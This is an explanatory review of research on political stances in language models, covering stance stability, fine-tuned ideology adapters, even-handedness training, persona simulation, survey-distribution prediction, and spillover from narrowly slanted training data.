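Each model answered every statement in a plain version, a version with a supporting argument and a version with a counter-argument. DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model, wrote the arguments as rhetorical questions. The counter-argument version also reverses the statement, so a model has to change its answer from "disagree" to "agree" to stay on the same side. Here is an invented example with two models:

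| Wording | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "The rich are too highly taxed." | Disagrees (left) | Disagrees (left) |
| The same claim, with an argument that high taxes drive investors abroad | Disagrees (left) | Agrees (right) |
| The reverse claim, with an argument that the rich can easily afford to pay | Agrees (left) | Agrees (left) |
| Label | Stable left | Unstable left |

The plain answer determines whether the label is left or right, and the other two answers determine whether it is stable or unstable.

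A model that agrees with everything would be labelled unstable right on this statement. That label is better than a firm right-wing one, but it doesn't distinguish a weakly held position from a habit of agreeing. The prompt also told the models to be as succinct as possible, and a classifier reduced each free-text answer to agreement or disagreement. Even an answer that the rich pay too much tax on wages and too little on inheritance would have to be classified as one or the other.

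### What right-wing training left in place

Eight of the 12 models leaned left overall and four leaned right. The left-leaning models took right-wing stances in 42 of 152 answers (27.6%), and the right-leaning models took left-wing stances in 26 of 76 (about 34%). Many of the stances that matched a model's overall lean were unstable. Stable stances that matched the lean made up 37.5% of the left-leaning models' answers and 44.7% of the right-leaning models' answers.

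Only three of the four right-leaning models had received right-wing training. The fourth appears to be a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights, which leaned right without that training. Right-wing training changed which side the other three took overall, but they still gave many left-wing answers on economic questions. If the DeepSeek model gave left-wing answers to no more than nine of its 19 statements, the three trained models gave at least 17 out of 57, or 30%.

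Some of those answers may not be training failures. "Governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public" counts as a left-wing statement, but few conservatives would disagree with it. "Protectionism is sometimes necessary in trade" also counts as left-wing, although tariffs are among Donald Trump's best-known policies. A model that had learned its politics perfectly from Truth Social might well agree with both statements.

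Kabir and colleagues ran a factor analysis to check whether the 19 statements mainly measure one thing. The first factor explained 62% of the variation the answers had in common, which supports a single left-right axis, but a second factor explained another 26%. For one statement, apparently the one about protectionism, the two factors together explained only 3% of the variation in answers.

### How well stability predicts change

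Kabir and colleagues conclude that when models are prompted or fine-tuned to adopt the opposite ideology, their unstable stances are more likely to change and their stable ones resist. Tables in an earlier version of the study show how often each kind of stance changed. Adding up the relevant entries gives the following shares of stances that switched sides, averaged over models:

| Attempted change | Stable stances that switched | Unstable stances that switched |
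|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning models told to be right-leaning | 42% | 54% |
| Right-leaning models told to be left-leaning | 48% | 58% |
| Left-leaning models trained on right-wing pairs | 62% | 75% |

Unstable stances switched more often than stable ones in all three comparisons, but only by 10 to 13 points. Under training, most of the stable left stances switched too, so "resist" is a strong word for what stable stances did. The training row covers only 57 answers from three models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B), so the gap there amounts to a few answers.

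The difference is clearer in how firmly the models held their new positions. When left-leaning models played a right-wing person, 34% of their unstable left stances became stable right ones, compared with 7% of their stable left stances. Prompting could thus get a model to state the opposite of a stable view, but seldom to defend it. Fine-tuning had a larger effect, turning 34% of the stable left stances and 58% of the unstable ones into stable right stances.

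The study's own consistency score is more favorable. It rates the three models' changes after training as consistent with their earlier stances on 53%, 58% and 84% of topics. But it counts a change from a stable left stance to an unstable right one as consistent, because the model had only one firm position on that topic. A change is inconsistent only if the model moves from one stable stance to a stable stance on the opposite side. That happened on nine topics across the three models, six of them in Llama 2 7B and one in Llama 2 13B. Kabir and colleagues also found that smaller models shifted more overall, though three models are too few to establish a rule about size.

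The study shows results for individual topics only in a colored grid and doesn't list the topics that resisted training. In an example from the tests with arguments, given in the 2025 version, models of either lean might strongly defend private healthcare yet easily shift on progressive taxation. A developer therefore can't assume that an adapter with a right-wing overall score will make a model argue for lower taxes.

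Kabir and colleagues describe the training as DPO on about 2,000 pairs and don't mention low-rank adapters, so the results are evidence about *PoliTune*'s data and training objective. They don't show whether a low rank made some stances harder to change. The researchers chose preference training because they assumed it would shift ideology without altering core reasoning. Korver and colleagues' audit supports that assumption for Llama, whose logic scores barely changed after right-wing training, but not for Mistral, whose scores fell to about chance.

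Like *PoliTune*, the study has no model trained on neutral text for comparison. Kamal and colleagues also found no distinct effect of political data on a second questionnaire, the 8 Values Test. Some of the switches after right-wing training might therefore have happened with any fine-tuning, and unstable stances would be the most likely to switch for that reason.

### Uncertainty as an explanation

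Kabir and colleagues suspected that a model gives way on a topic because it is uncertain about it. They tested this with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. The experimenter collects ten answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69.

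The researchers then measured how well entropy separates unstable stances from stable ones, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unstable stance has higher entropy than a randomly chosen stable one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The best model scored 0.78 and most scored above 0.6, but the lowest scored 0.54.

Each score is based on only 19 statements. With about ten stable and nine unstable stances, an AUROC of 0.78 has a standard error of roughly 0.11, so much of the difference between models could be chance. A model whose answers to a question vary between attempts will also often change its answer when someone adds an argument, whatever the argument says. Entropy may therefore measure nearly the same thing as the stability test, and even a perfect score would not show why the model is uncertain about taxation but not about healthcare.

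A better test would replace the arguments with irrelevant text of the same length. D'Avenia and Basile's experiment with paragraphs about tables and sinks suggests that some stances would change even then. Kabir and colleagues repeated their test with three different sets of arguments, and a stable stance under one set almost never became a stable opposite stance under another. But many topics had no stable stance under any of the three sets, including 10 of the 19 topics for Mistral 7B.

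The test also uses only one statement per topic, so it can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the wording. A model's trained stance may fail on "The rich are too highly taxed" but hold firmly against a cut in the top tax rate. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) measures stances toward politicians' social media posts using several prompts per post, which would help here. The model answers five direct questions about matters such as agreement and support, and is also asked to reply to the post and comment on it.

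### Issues that prompts could not move

Some stances stay the same when the prompt changes, even in models with no partisan training. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues, mostly from Asia, the Middle East and Eastern Europe, without training the models. After asking each question directly, they added an argument against the model's answer, gave arguments for both sides, reversed the question, or translated it into a local language. They used three paraphrases for each method and counted the majority answer as the stance.

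In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, no method changed the stance. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on only five issues and Mistral 7B on 19. Mistral also had the most topics without a stable stance in Kabir and colleagues' repeated test, although the two studies used different versions of the model.

No method changed any model's stance on whether Palestinians are oppressed or whether the 2017 blockade of Qatar was justified. By majority vote, all nine models answered yes to the first question and no to the second, but two of them said the blockade was justified in response to at least one paraphrase of the direct question.

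The question of whether demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring had the most changes, 17 across all models and methods. GPT-5 first answered yes, then answered no after a brief counter-argument. Both answers described much the same causes, including unemployment, corruption, anger at the authorities and a desire for dignity and political change. They differed mainly in whether GPT-5 called democracy the main driver or a means to other ends. A model's verdict on a complex topic like this can reverse while its account of the facts barely changes, so training only the verdict might not teach it much about the subject.

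Alali and colleagues call translation the most effective method of changing a model's stance. Among the seven models that could answer translated questions, it changed 30 of 126 stances (24%), compared with 27 of 168 (16%) for an opposing argument. But translation had an advantage on disputes between countries with different languages, because a change in either language counted. On the dispute over the Aegean islands, GPT-4o-mini sided with Greece when asked in Greek and with Turkey when asked in Turkish. An adapter trained and tested only in English could therefore appear to have fixed a stance that still changes in another language, although this experiment tested no adapters.

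The models' original training plausibly explains why some stances don't change. Under every method, DeepSeek kept its pro-government answers on Tibet, the South China Sea, artificial islands and China's treatment of minorities, but two methods changed its answer on human rights violations in Xinjiang. The arguments in this study were only about a sentence long, and stronger ones might have changed more stances. Another language model labelled the stances, and its labels were right for 58 of the 60 answers that humans checked.

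### Training for equal treatment

A developer can train a model to treat opposing sides alike instead of taking a side. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with a low-rank adapter on Qwen3-14B in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They wanted to reduce what they call covert political bias, in which a model treats comparable subjects differently without stating a position. In their example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity when asked, but declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam" and offered a narrower critique with several qualifications.

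To measure this, Phan and colleagues drew up 50 pairs of subjects, one associated with the left and the other with the right, such as socialism and capitalism or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked models to describe or argue how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is, using five wordings for each of these four questions, which gave 50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 pairs of answers per model. An LLM judge scored each pair for Sentiment Consistency, which is higher when the two answers are framed alike. It also scored how helpful each answer was, and the average of those scores is called Helpfulness Consistency.

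Either measure is easy to satisfy alone. A model that hedges about everything treats both sides alike but helps no one. One that enthusiastically argues whatever it is asked to may still use different rhetorical tricks for each side.

The adapter was therefore trained on 500 prompts of each of two kinds. The first kind asks how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position is, and a judge rewards direct and substantive answers. The second asks the model to "tell me about" a controversial topic. For each of these topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro had already written one subtly left-wing and one subtly right-wing answer. The judge, also Gemini, scored the trained model's answer from 1 (left) to 5 (right) by comparing it with those two, and gave a separate helpfulness grade from 0 to 2. The reward for an answer y to a prompt x is the product of two terms:

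$$r(y \mid x) = r_{\text{bias}} \times r_{\text{help}}$$

The first term is 4 for a balanced answer, 2 for a slightly slanted one and 1 for a strongly slanted one. The second is 3 for a substantive answer, 1 for fence-sitting and 0 for a useless answer. Their product is 12 for a balanced, substantive answer, 6 for a slightly slanted, substantive one and only 4 for balanced fence-sitting. Training used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and learns to favor those scoring above the group's average. Unlike the *PoliTune* pairs, this reward favors answers that engage with the subject.

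GPT-5.5, which had no part in the training, judged the final tests. The table gives the main scores in percent:

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 20.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-14B with the adapter | 61.5 | 95.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4 | 87.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 64.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with an even-handedness prompt | 50.8 | 52.4 |

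The adapter clearly changed the model's behavior, and three other judges also ranked it first. But Helpfulness Consistency is an average and doesn't measure the gap between sides, so a model that helped one side more than the other could still score fairly high. On a separate benchmark with differently worded requests from opposing sides, the share of pairs handled alike rose from 82% to 98%, which is better evidence of equal treatment.

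The comparison with prompting is less conclusive because Phan and colleagues tried Anthropic's even-handedness prompt on Claude and the adapter on Qwen. The prompt made Claude more balanced but less helpful, and the researchers conclude that prompting alone doesn't remove covert bias.

Framing was much harder to equalize than helpfulness. Sentiment Consistency was lowest, at 52.2%, when the prompt asked for evidence that a subject is good or bad. Some of the remaining difference may be legitimate. For example, meditation and prayer are one of the 50 pairs, and if the evidence for the benefits of one is stronger, a model that treated both the same would misrepresent the research.

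The training target has a similar problem, because "balanced" means halfway between two answers that Gemini wrote. Phan and colleagues list false balance among the manipulative techniques they want to remove, and acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position. The midpoint also depends on which model writes the two answers. When they tried GPT-5.5, only 44.6% of its answer pairs differed enough to be usable, compared with 97.6% of Gemini's.

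The equal-treatment adapter also changed the model's own preferences. Phan and colleagues had Qwen choose between American policy proposals and placed it on an axis with simulated politicians, with the simulated Joe Biden at −9.4 and the simulated Mitt Romney at +9.5. The adapter moved Qwen from −8.1 to −5.0, closer to the center but still well on the Democratic side.

In another test, the model chose between outcomes affecting different groups of people, and its choices implied the relative value of a life in each group. Training reduced the typical gap between political groups and moderates from a factor of about 28 to about 5. The gap for famous individuals, measured against the value the model placed on itself, fell only from about 35 to about 15, because a few highly polarizing figures still received very low values.

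All of these tests used single questions, so they do not show whether the model would stay even-handed after a user had revealed a political opinion or argued for one over several turns.

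## Political positions finer than left and right

Training adapters only for left and right groups a socialist with a cautious Democrat. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) trained low-rank adapters for five American political positions: progressive left, left wing, center, right wing and conservative right. They used Phi-2 (a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion weights), Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

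Neighboring positions in this scheme differ mainly in the pace of change they favor and their willingness to compromise. On energy, the progressive left would ban fossil fuels immediately, the left wing would move to renewables over a decade, and the center would offer tax incentives that both parties can accept. The right wing wants mainstream conservative policies with some flexibility, while the conservative right rejects compromise on principle.

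### Training data from politicians' records

Paschalides and colleagues collected 250,760 statements by 447 American politicians from a website that tracks their views. To place each politician, they used a score based on which members of Congress support each other's bills. In a matrix P, the entry in row i and column j counts how often member i co-sponsored a bill that member j introduced. A standard factorization then splits the matrix into separate patterns:

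$$P = U S V^T$$

The first row of Vᵀ mostly reflects how active each member is, and the second usually orders members politically from left to right. Rescaling the second row gives each member a score between 0 (left) and 1 (right); Kamala Harris, for example, scored 0.07. A clustering algorithm then divided the scale into five parts.

Every statement gets the label of the politician who made it, even if the statement is unusual for that position. For example, Joe Biden's record on abortion includes opposition to federal funding in 2007 and "unequivocal support for abortion rights" in 2019. Both would be labeled with the same ideology.

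The adapters learned from four tasks. For question answering, GPT-4o rewrote the statements as first-person opinions and supplied a neutral question for each. In the manifesto task, the model filled in missing phrases in sentences from the Democratic and Republican manifestos. There was no centrist manifesto, so GPT-4o wrote 800 centrist sentences. In the bill task, the model listed the subjects a bill covers. The target answers were neutral labels from Congress's research service and were the same for every position, so the adapters learned more about the language of legislation than about a political view.

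The ranking task is the one aimed most directly at fine distinctions. The model ordered five statements on one issue, one from each position, by how much it agreed with them. To build these sets, a program kept swapping statements to raise the score

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, c(q_i, q_j), \qquad w_{ij} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } j - i = 1 \\ j - i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

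where c is a classifier's estimate of the probability that two statements contradict each other. A contradiction between the two extremes adds up to 4 points, but one between neighbors subtracts up to 1. This produces tidy sets that run smoothly from left to right. Unfortunately, it also filters out the disagreements between neighbors, which are what a five-position scheme is supposed to capture.

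Paschalides and colleagues first trained broad left, right and center versions on the manifestos, bills and questions. They then used the questions and rankings to split the left version into progressive-left and left-wing versions, and the right version into right-wing and conservative-right versions. They also trained the center version further. The adapters had rank 16 and an α of 16. For comparison, the researchers tested the original models with the ideology named in the prompt.

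### Rankings and questionnaires

The first evaluation again used Spearman's correlation, here to compare how versions of a model with different training ranked the same held-out statements. With five statements, swapping two adjacent ones gives 0.9 and reversing the whole list gives −1. The adapters at the political extremes produced clearly different rankings. When the prompt also named the ideology, the rankings from Mistral's progressive-left and conservative-right adapters had a correlation of −0.61.

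The results for neighboring positions are hard to interpret. The correlation between Phi-2's two left positions was 0.38 when the original model was prompted. After training, it was 0.45 according to the study's main text but 0.32 according to its appendix, so it is unclear whether training made the positions more or less alike. In the appendix, Llama's two left positions became less alike (from 0.77 to 0.51), but its two right positions became more alike (from 0.45 to 0.78). There is also no target for these correlations, because nobody measured how similarly real politicians in neighboring groups would rank the statements.

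The questionnaires give a clearer result, with the five adapters producing about three positions. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, training widened the average gap between the progressive left and the center from 2.4 to 7.4 points. It also separated the center from the left wing and the right wing. But the gap between the two left positions grew only from 0.7 to 1.0 points, and the gap between the two right positions from 0.4 to 1.9. Neither was statistically significant. Naming the ideology in the adapted model's prompt added little.

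The tests may be part of the problem, because someone who wants to ban fossil fuels today could give the same answer to a statement about the environment as someone who wants to phase them out over ten years. A sample answer from Phi-2's conservative-right adapter suggests that the training also fell short. The position is defined by its refusal to compromise, but the adapter gave a fairly mild answer when asked about greater social acceptance of transgender people. It chose "somewhat bad for society", the second most negative of five options, and added that this is a complex issue and that everyone deserves respect.

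### Votes on bills

In the third evaluation, the models decided whether to co-sponsor 1,000 bills. Paschalides and colleagues calculated an ideology score from these choices in the same way as for members of Congress, so the two can be compared directly. Each cell for the models gives the scores of Phi-2, Mistral and Llama, in that order. The human average for the conservative right is calculated from the study's standardized scores.

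| Position | Real politicians | Original models, prompted | Models with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive left | 0.11 | 0.15, 0.12, 0.11 | 0.24, 0.23, 0.26 |
| Left wing | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.20, 0.22 | 0.36, 0.34, 0.28 |
| Center | 0.45 | 0.46, 0.43, 0.38 | 0.47, 0.50, 0.46 |
| Right wing | 0.69 | 0.74, 0.75, 0.79 | 0.78, 0.72, 0.63 |
| Conservative right | about 0.82 | 0.87, 0.88, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.79, 0.79 |

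All the models put the five positions in the correct order, but the progressive-left adapters voted roughly like real left-wing politicians, and Llama's two left adapters were almost indistinguishable. On both left positions, the original models, when prompted, came closer to the real politicians than the adapters did. On the right, the adapters for Mistral and Llama did somewhat better than prompts.

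This test doesn't support the conclusion by Paschalides and colleagues that fine-tuning consistently beat prompting. Their stated standard for success is a score within one standard deviation of the real average, and prompts and adapters each met it in 7 of 15 cases. When marking the results, they apply a looser standard, which adapters met in 13 cases and prompts in 8. Their standardized scores also imply different human averages for the two left positions, about 0.16 and 0.31, which would make the left-wing adapters look much better. The models' input also included the party of each bill's sponsor, so they could distinguish left from right without relying on the bill's content.

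### People with mixed views

Even five perfectly distinct adapters would misrepresent many voters. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) reports that, in American survey data, 44.5% of self-described liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

Liu and colleagues tested whether models can speak for such people, using prompts and no adapters. Each prompt described a person by a group and a stance, such as a liberal who wants higher military spending. The researchers call this persona incongruous if survey respondents in the group are less likely than others to hold the stance. Seven models wrote statements for 60 stances, and GPT-4 judged which of two opposing stances each statement supported. The table gives the percentage of statements that supported the requested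 stance.

| Subject of the stance | No group named | Stance typical of the group | Stance unusual for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

The study's headline finding is that models are 9.7% less steerable towards incongruous personas. That figure is the average, in percentage points, of the three gaps between the last two columns. For politics alone, the gap is 16.6 points. Naming a group made almost no difference to steerability when the stance fitted the group, but reduced it a lot when the stance didn't fit. Models sometimes argued for the stereotypical view even when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite.

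The gap was larger for stances on which the two groups disagree more, and this disagreement accounted for about a third of the variation in the gap for political stances. GPT-3.5 supported the requested stance most often overall, but its rate fell from 100% to 83.5% on politics. It also wrote the least varied statements, so a model can follow a persona reliably and still give a narrow picture of it.

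Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three recent models the profiles of real survey respondents. The models' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as the respondents' own, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on every measure, although it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

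Making the model answer more randomly weakens the correlations, but the simulated person then gives different answers when asked the same question twice. A real liberal who supports military spending usually still supports it ten days later. On Qwen, methods that add randomness reduced the consistency of repeated answers to between 33% and 59% of the human level.

Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona lasting departures from its party's line. For example, a prompt might describe someone as more conservative on taxes than most people who share their general politics. Personas with little interest in politics received more of these departures. The researchers also adjusted the output probabilities to make answers more consistent and to match published survey totals. When consistency was set close to the human level, this method reproduced the real correlations better than the alternatives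 in all six tests on two open models. Its errors were still larger than the differences between two samples of real people.

That method involves no training. Bang and colleagues cite two discouraging 2026 experiments on fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues found that neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey. Shi and Haupt found that simulated philosophers' answers were too strongly correlated across questions, and that DPO only partly corrected this. The choice of training data probably matters. If every example for a position comes with a single party-like label, as in the five-ideology data, training gives an adapter little information about which views vary independently of that label.

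### Training on the whole spread of answers

Members of the same group also hold different opinions. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict what share of a group would choose each answer to a survey question. Their data set, SubPOP, contains 3,229 training questions from the Pew Research Center, with the answers of 22 groups such as Republicans, Southerners and Hindus.

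The prompt names a group and asks a multiple-choice question. The model's probabilities for the option letters are its prediction of how the group's answers divide. Suh and colleagues did use low-rank adapters, with rank 8 and an α of 32, on two kinds of attention matrix. For a question q and a group g, training reduces

$$D = \sum_a p_H(a \mid q, g)\, \ln \frac{p_H(a \mid q, g)}{p_\theta(a \mid q, g)}$$

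averaged over all questions and groups. Here p_H is the share of the group that chose answer a, and p_θ is the probability that the model gives that answer. This quantity, the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two distributions match. It becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose.

Suppose 60% of a group wants the city to cap rents and 40% does not. The next table compares five possible predictions of this split. The last column gives the distance, which is the share of people whose answers would have to change for the prediction to match the real result.

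| Predicted support | Majority view correct? | Loss D | Distance from the real split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | Tie | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 40% | No | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 90% | Yes | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 99% | Yes | 1.18 | 0.39 |

If the training data contain only the group's most common answer, "Yes", the loss is −ln p, where p is the predicted support, and it keeps falling as p rises towards 100%. The model ends up with the right majority view, but its prediction is further from the group's real support of 60% than a prediction of 50%, or even one of 40%, which gets the majority wrong. It would also exaggerate the division between groups. If another group split 40 to 60, the two groups would differ by 20 percentage points in reality but by nearly 100 in the model's predictions.

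Suh and colleagues found much the same in practice with Llama 2 7B. They measured distance in a similar way, but counted a move between neighboring options, such as "very likely" and "somewhat likely", as smaller than a move across the whole scale. With prompting alone, the average distance was 0.173. Training on only the most common answer reduced it to 0.163, and training on the full distribution reduced it to 0.106. When they repeated each question 100 times with answers in their real proportions, the distance was 0.107. Training on individual answers therefore works nearly as well as training on percentages, as long as the minority's answers stay in the data.

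The training objective matters too. With ordinary SFT on individual answers, the expected loss in the rent example is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at 60%. DPO behaves differently. Suppose the model starts at 50%, and "Yes" is the preferred answer in 60% of the pairs and "No" in the other 40%. If these are the only two answers, the DPO loss is lowest when

$$\sigma(\beta \Delta) = 0.6, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = \frac{\ln 1.5}{\beta}$$

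where Δ is the change in the log odds of "Yes". With β at 0.1, the value in *PoliTune*, Δ is about 4.05. The odds become roughly 57 to 1, or 98% support. Training may stop before it gets that far, but the objective pushes a modest majority towards near-unanimity even when the minority is fairly represented in the data.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, provide newer evidence that SFT can preserve disagreement. They used low-rank adapters to train four models with 2 to 4 billion weights on individual answers to three large surveys. To measure diversity, they calculated the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide:

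$$C = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

For a 60–40 split, C is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. A model that always answers "Yes" has a C of 1, or 1.9 times the human value. Before training, the median ratio of the model's C to the human C was between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of the four models. With enough training data, the ratio came close to 1 for all four models on all three surveys. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the model's C and the human C can't exceed the square root of the divergence D that Suh and colleagues minimize, so a sufficiently accurate prediction also has roughly the right diversity. But a model can match the human C and still get the majority wrong, for example by predicting 40% support when the real figure is 60%.

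### Questions and groups outside the training data

SubPOP's practical value depends on how well it works for questions that no survey has asked yet. Suh and colleagues tested two sets of new questions, one from other Pew surveys and one from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The figures below are average distances from the real answers, and the prompted results use the best prompt for each model.

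| Model | Pew, prompted | Pew, with adapter | General Social Survey, prompted | General Social Survey, with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

The adapters reduced the distance by 32 to 42% in these figures, less than the study's headline figure of up to 46%. Resampling the human respondents gives a distance of about 0.03, so even the best adapter is about three times as far from the real answers as one sample of people is from another. Giving every option equal probability would give a distance of 0.178 on the Pew questions, so the prompted Llama 2 7B was hardly better than guessing.

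The improvement also varied by topic. For Llama 2 7B, the distance fell from 0.159 to 0.053 on a survey about trust in science, but only from 0.191 to 0.145 on one about guns. More training data would help, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the training set gave about three quarters of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce Mistral's distance to 0.07, still more than twice the human figure.

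The adapter worked nearly as well for groups outside its training data as for those in it. It closed an average of 46.7% of the gap between prompting and the human figure for the 22 groups in the training data, and 43.1% for the others. The training data included liberals and conservatives but not people who call themselves "very liberal" or "very conservative", and the adapter closed more than half of the gap for both. It did worst for people whose race was recorded as "other" (27.5%) and for Orthodox Christians (29.8%). "Other" is a catch-all category, and its members' views are hard to infer from those of other racial groups.

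This is better evidence for finer political distinctions than the five-ideology adapters provide, but the task is much easier. SubPOP's adapters choose among fixed options and don't have to explain or argue for a position. They also predict each question separately, which doesn't resolve the problem of mixed views. If 60% of a group supports rent caps and 60% supports higher military spending, the share that supports both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. An adapter could predict both percentages perfectly without learning how many people hold both views.

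## Narrow training data that shifts views on unrelated topics

Training a model to favor lower taxes often changes its answers about prison sentences too, even though a person who wants lower taxes may hold almost any view on prisons. This is spillover, a change in behavior on topics that were absent from the training data. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated it early on with openly political data. Training on a small number of ideological examples about one topic changed models' answers on that topic and on unrelated ones.

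Later experiments used data that look much less political. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one version of a model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal version to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. Both versions gave political answers that differed greatly from the original model's, but the answers usually changed in the same way and showed no clear liberal or conservative lean.

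Together with Kamal and colleagues' results for neutral text, this suggests that almost any training might disturb a model's political answers. To show that the slant of the data affects answers on unrelated topics, experimenters have to train versions of the model on data with opposite slants and find that their answers on those topics diverge.

### Two hundred answers about economics

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, ran such an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They collected 200 economics questions and had a language model write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each. On the question of what determines the best tax base, the right-leaning answer is to tax consumption, because taxes on capital discourage investment; the left-leaning answer is to tax capital income and wealth, because they are concentrated at the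 top; and the balanced answer describes the trade-offs. All the answers are in dry academic prose, and the researchers checked that none strayed from economics.

Their other, smaller sets include 100 answers about musical taste, 100 about food safety, 62 about business and finance, and 50 about workplace policy. Most of the data are factually defensible and would pass a moderation filter.

The researchers used OpenAI's commercial service to train GPT-4.1 on each set for four passes. OpenAI does not disclose how the service changes the weights, so the GPT-4.1 results are evidence about supervised fine-tuning, but not necessarily about low-rank adapters. The researchers also used the same data to train adapters on a much smaller model, Gemma 3 12B.

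### Breadth and amplification

For each test prompt, an LLM judge (GPT-4.1 again) scored the political lean of five answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). If s̄ is the average score, the shift on prompt p in category k is

$$\Delta_k(p) = \bar{s}_k(p, \text{trained model}) - \bar{s}_k(p, \text{original model})$$

A negative number means a move to the right. Graham and colleagues averaged the shifts within each category and counted a category as moved if the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. They use "breadth of the generalization" to mean the range of categories that moved.

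Their second measure, amplification, compares training with prompting. They put five of the training examples in the original model's system prompt, with an instruction to keep the same perspective "across all topics", and measured the shift again. Amplification is the difference:

$$A_k = \Delta_k^{\text{trained}} - \Delta_k^{\text{prompted}}$$

The table gives the shifts on ten subjects outside economics. The prompted figures are averages over five random draws of the examples.

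| Category | Trained, right | Trained, left | Trained, balanced | Prompted, right | Prompted, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 | +0.07 | +0.18 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 | −0.08 | +0.13 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | +0.20 | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.14 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.06 | +0.15 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.13 |
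| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.03 | −0.03 | +0.15 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.04 | −0.02 | +0.15 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 | 0.00 | +0.19 |
| Moral questions | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.14 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 | −0.03 | +0.14 |

The two slanted versions moved apart in every category, by a third to a half of the scale. The study's main averages are −0.19 for right-leaning training and +0.17 for left-leaning training, slightly less than the averages of these columns. Answers to control questions about hobbies such as jigsaw puzzles barely changed.

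The balanced answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, by a small but significant amount in all ten categories. Graham and colleagues suggest that balanced economics still has right-wing implications compared with the model's starting point. A simpler explanation may be that the model learned to take middle positions and did the same on other subjects. On new economics questions, the original model scored 0.54, slightly to the left, and the balanced version scored 0.50, the exact midpoint, so moving to the middle meant moving to the right. Either way, a developer who used these answers to train a neutral economics assistant would also change what it says about policing.

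### Uneven spillover on survey questions

The judge could be responding to tone, so Graham and colleagues repeated the test with 159 questions that each offer a right-wing and a left-wing option. The right-trained version chose the left-wing option 23% of the time, the balanced version 60% and the left-trained version 84%.

They also used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center. They scored each model by how close its answers were to Democrats' answers, minus how close they were to Republicans'. On average, the original model scored +0.05, the right-trained version +0.01 and the left-trained version +0.07. The gap between the two slanted versions varied widely by topic. It was 0.24 on a 2020 survey about guns, 0.14 on economic inequality, and no more than about 0.01 on race, automation, privacy and trust in science.

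For automation, that may only mean that Democrats and Republicans give similar answers, in which case this score can't show a shift. That explanation seems unlikely for race. In the free-text essays, answers about science moved by about 0.2 in each direction, so the spread looks much more even there than in the survey answers.

### Music, workplaces and wellness

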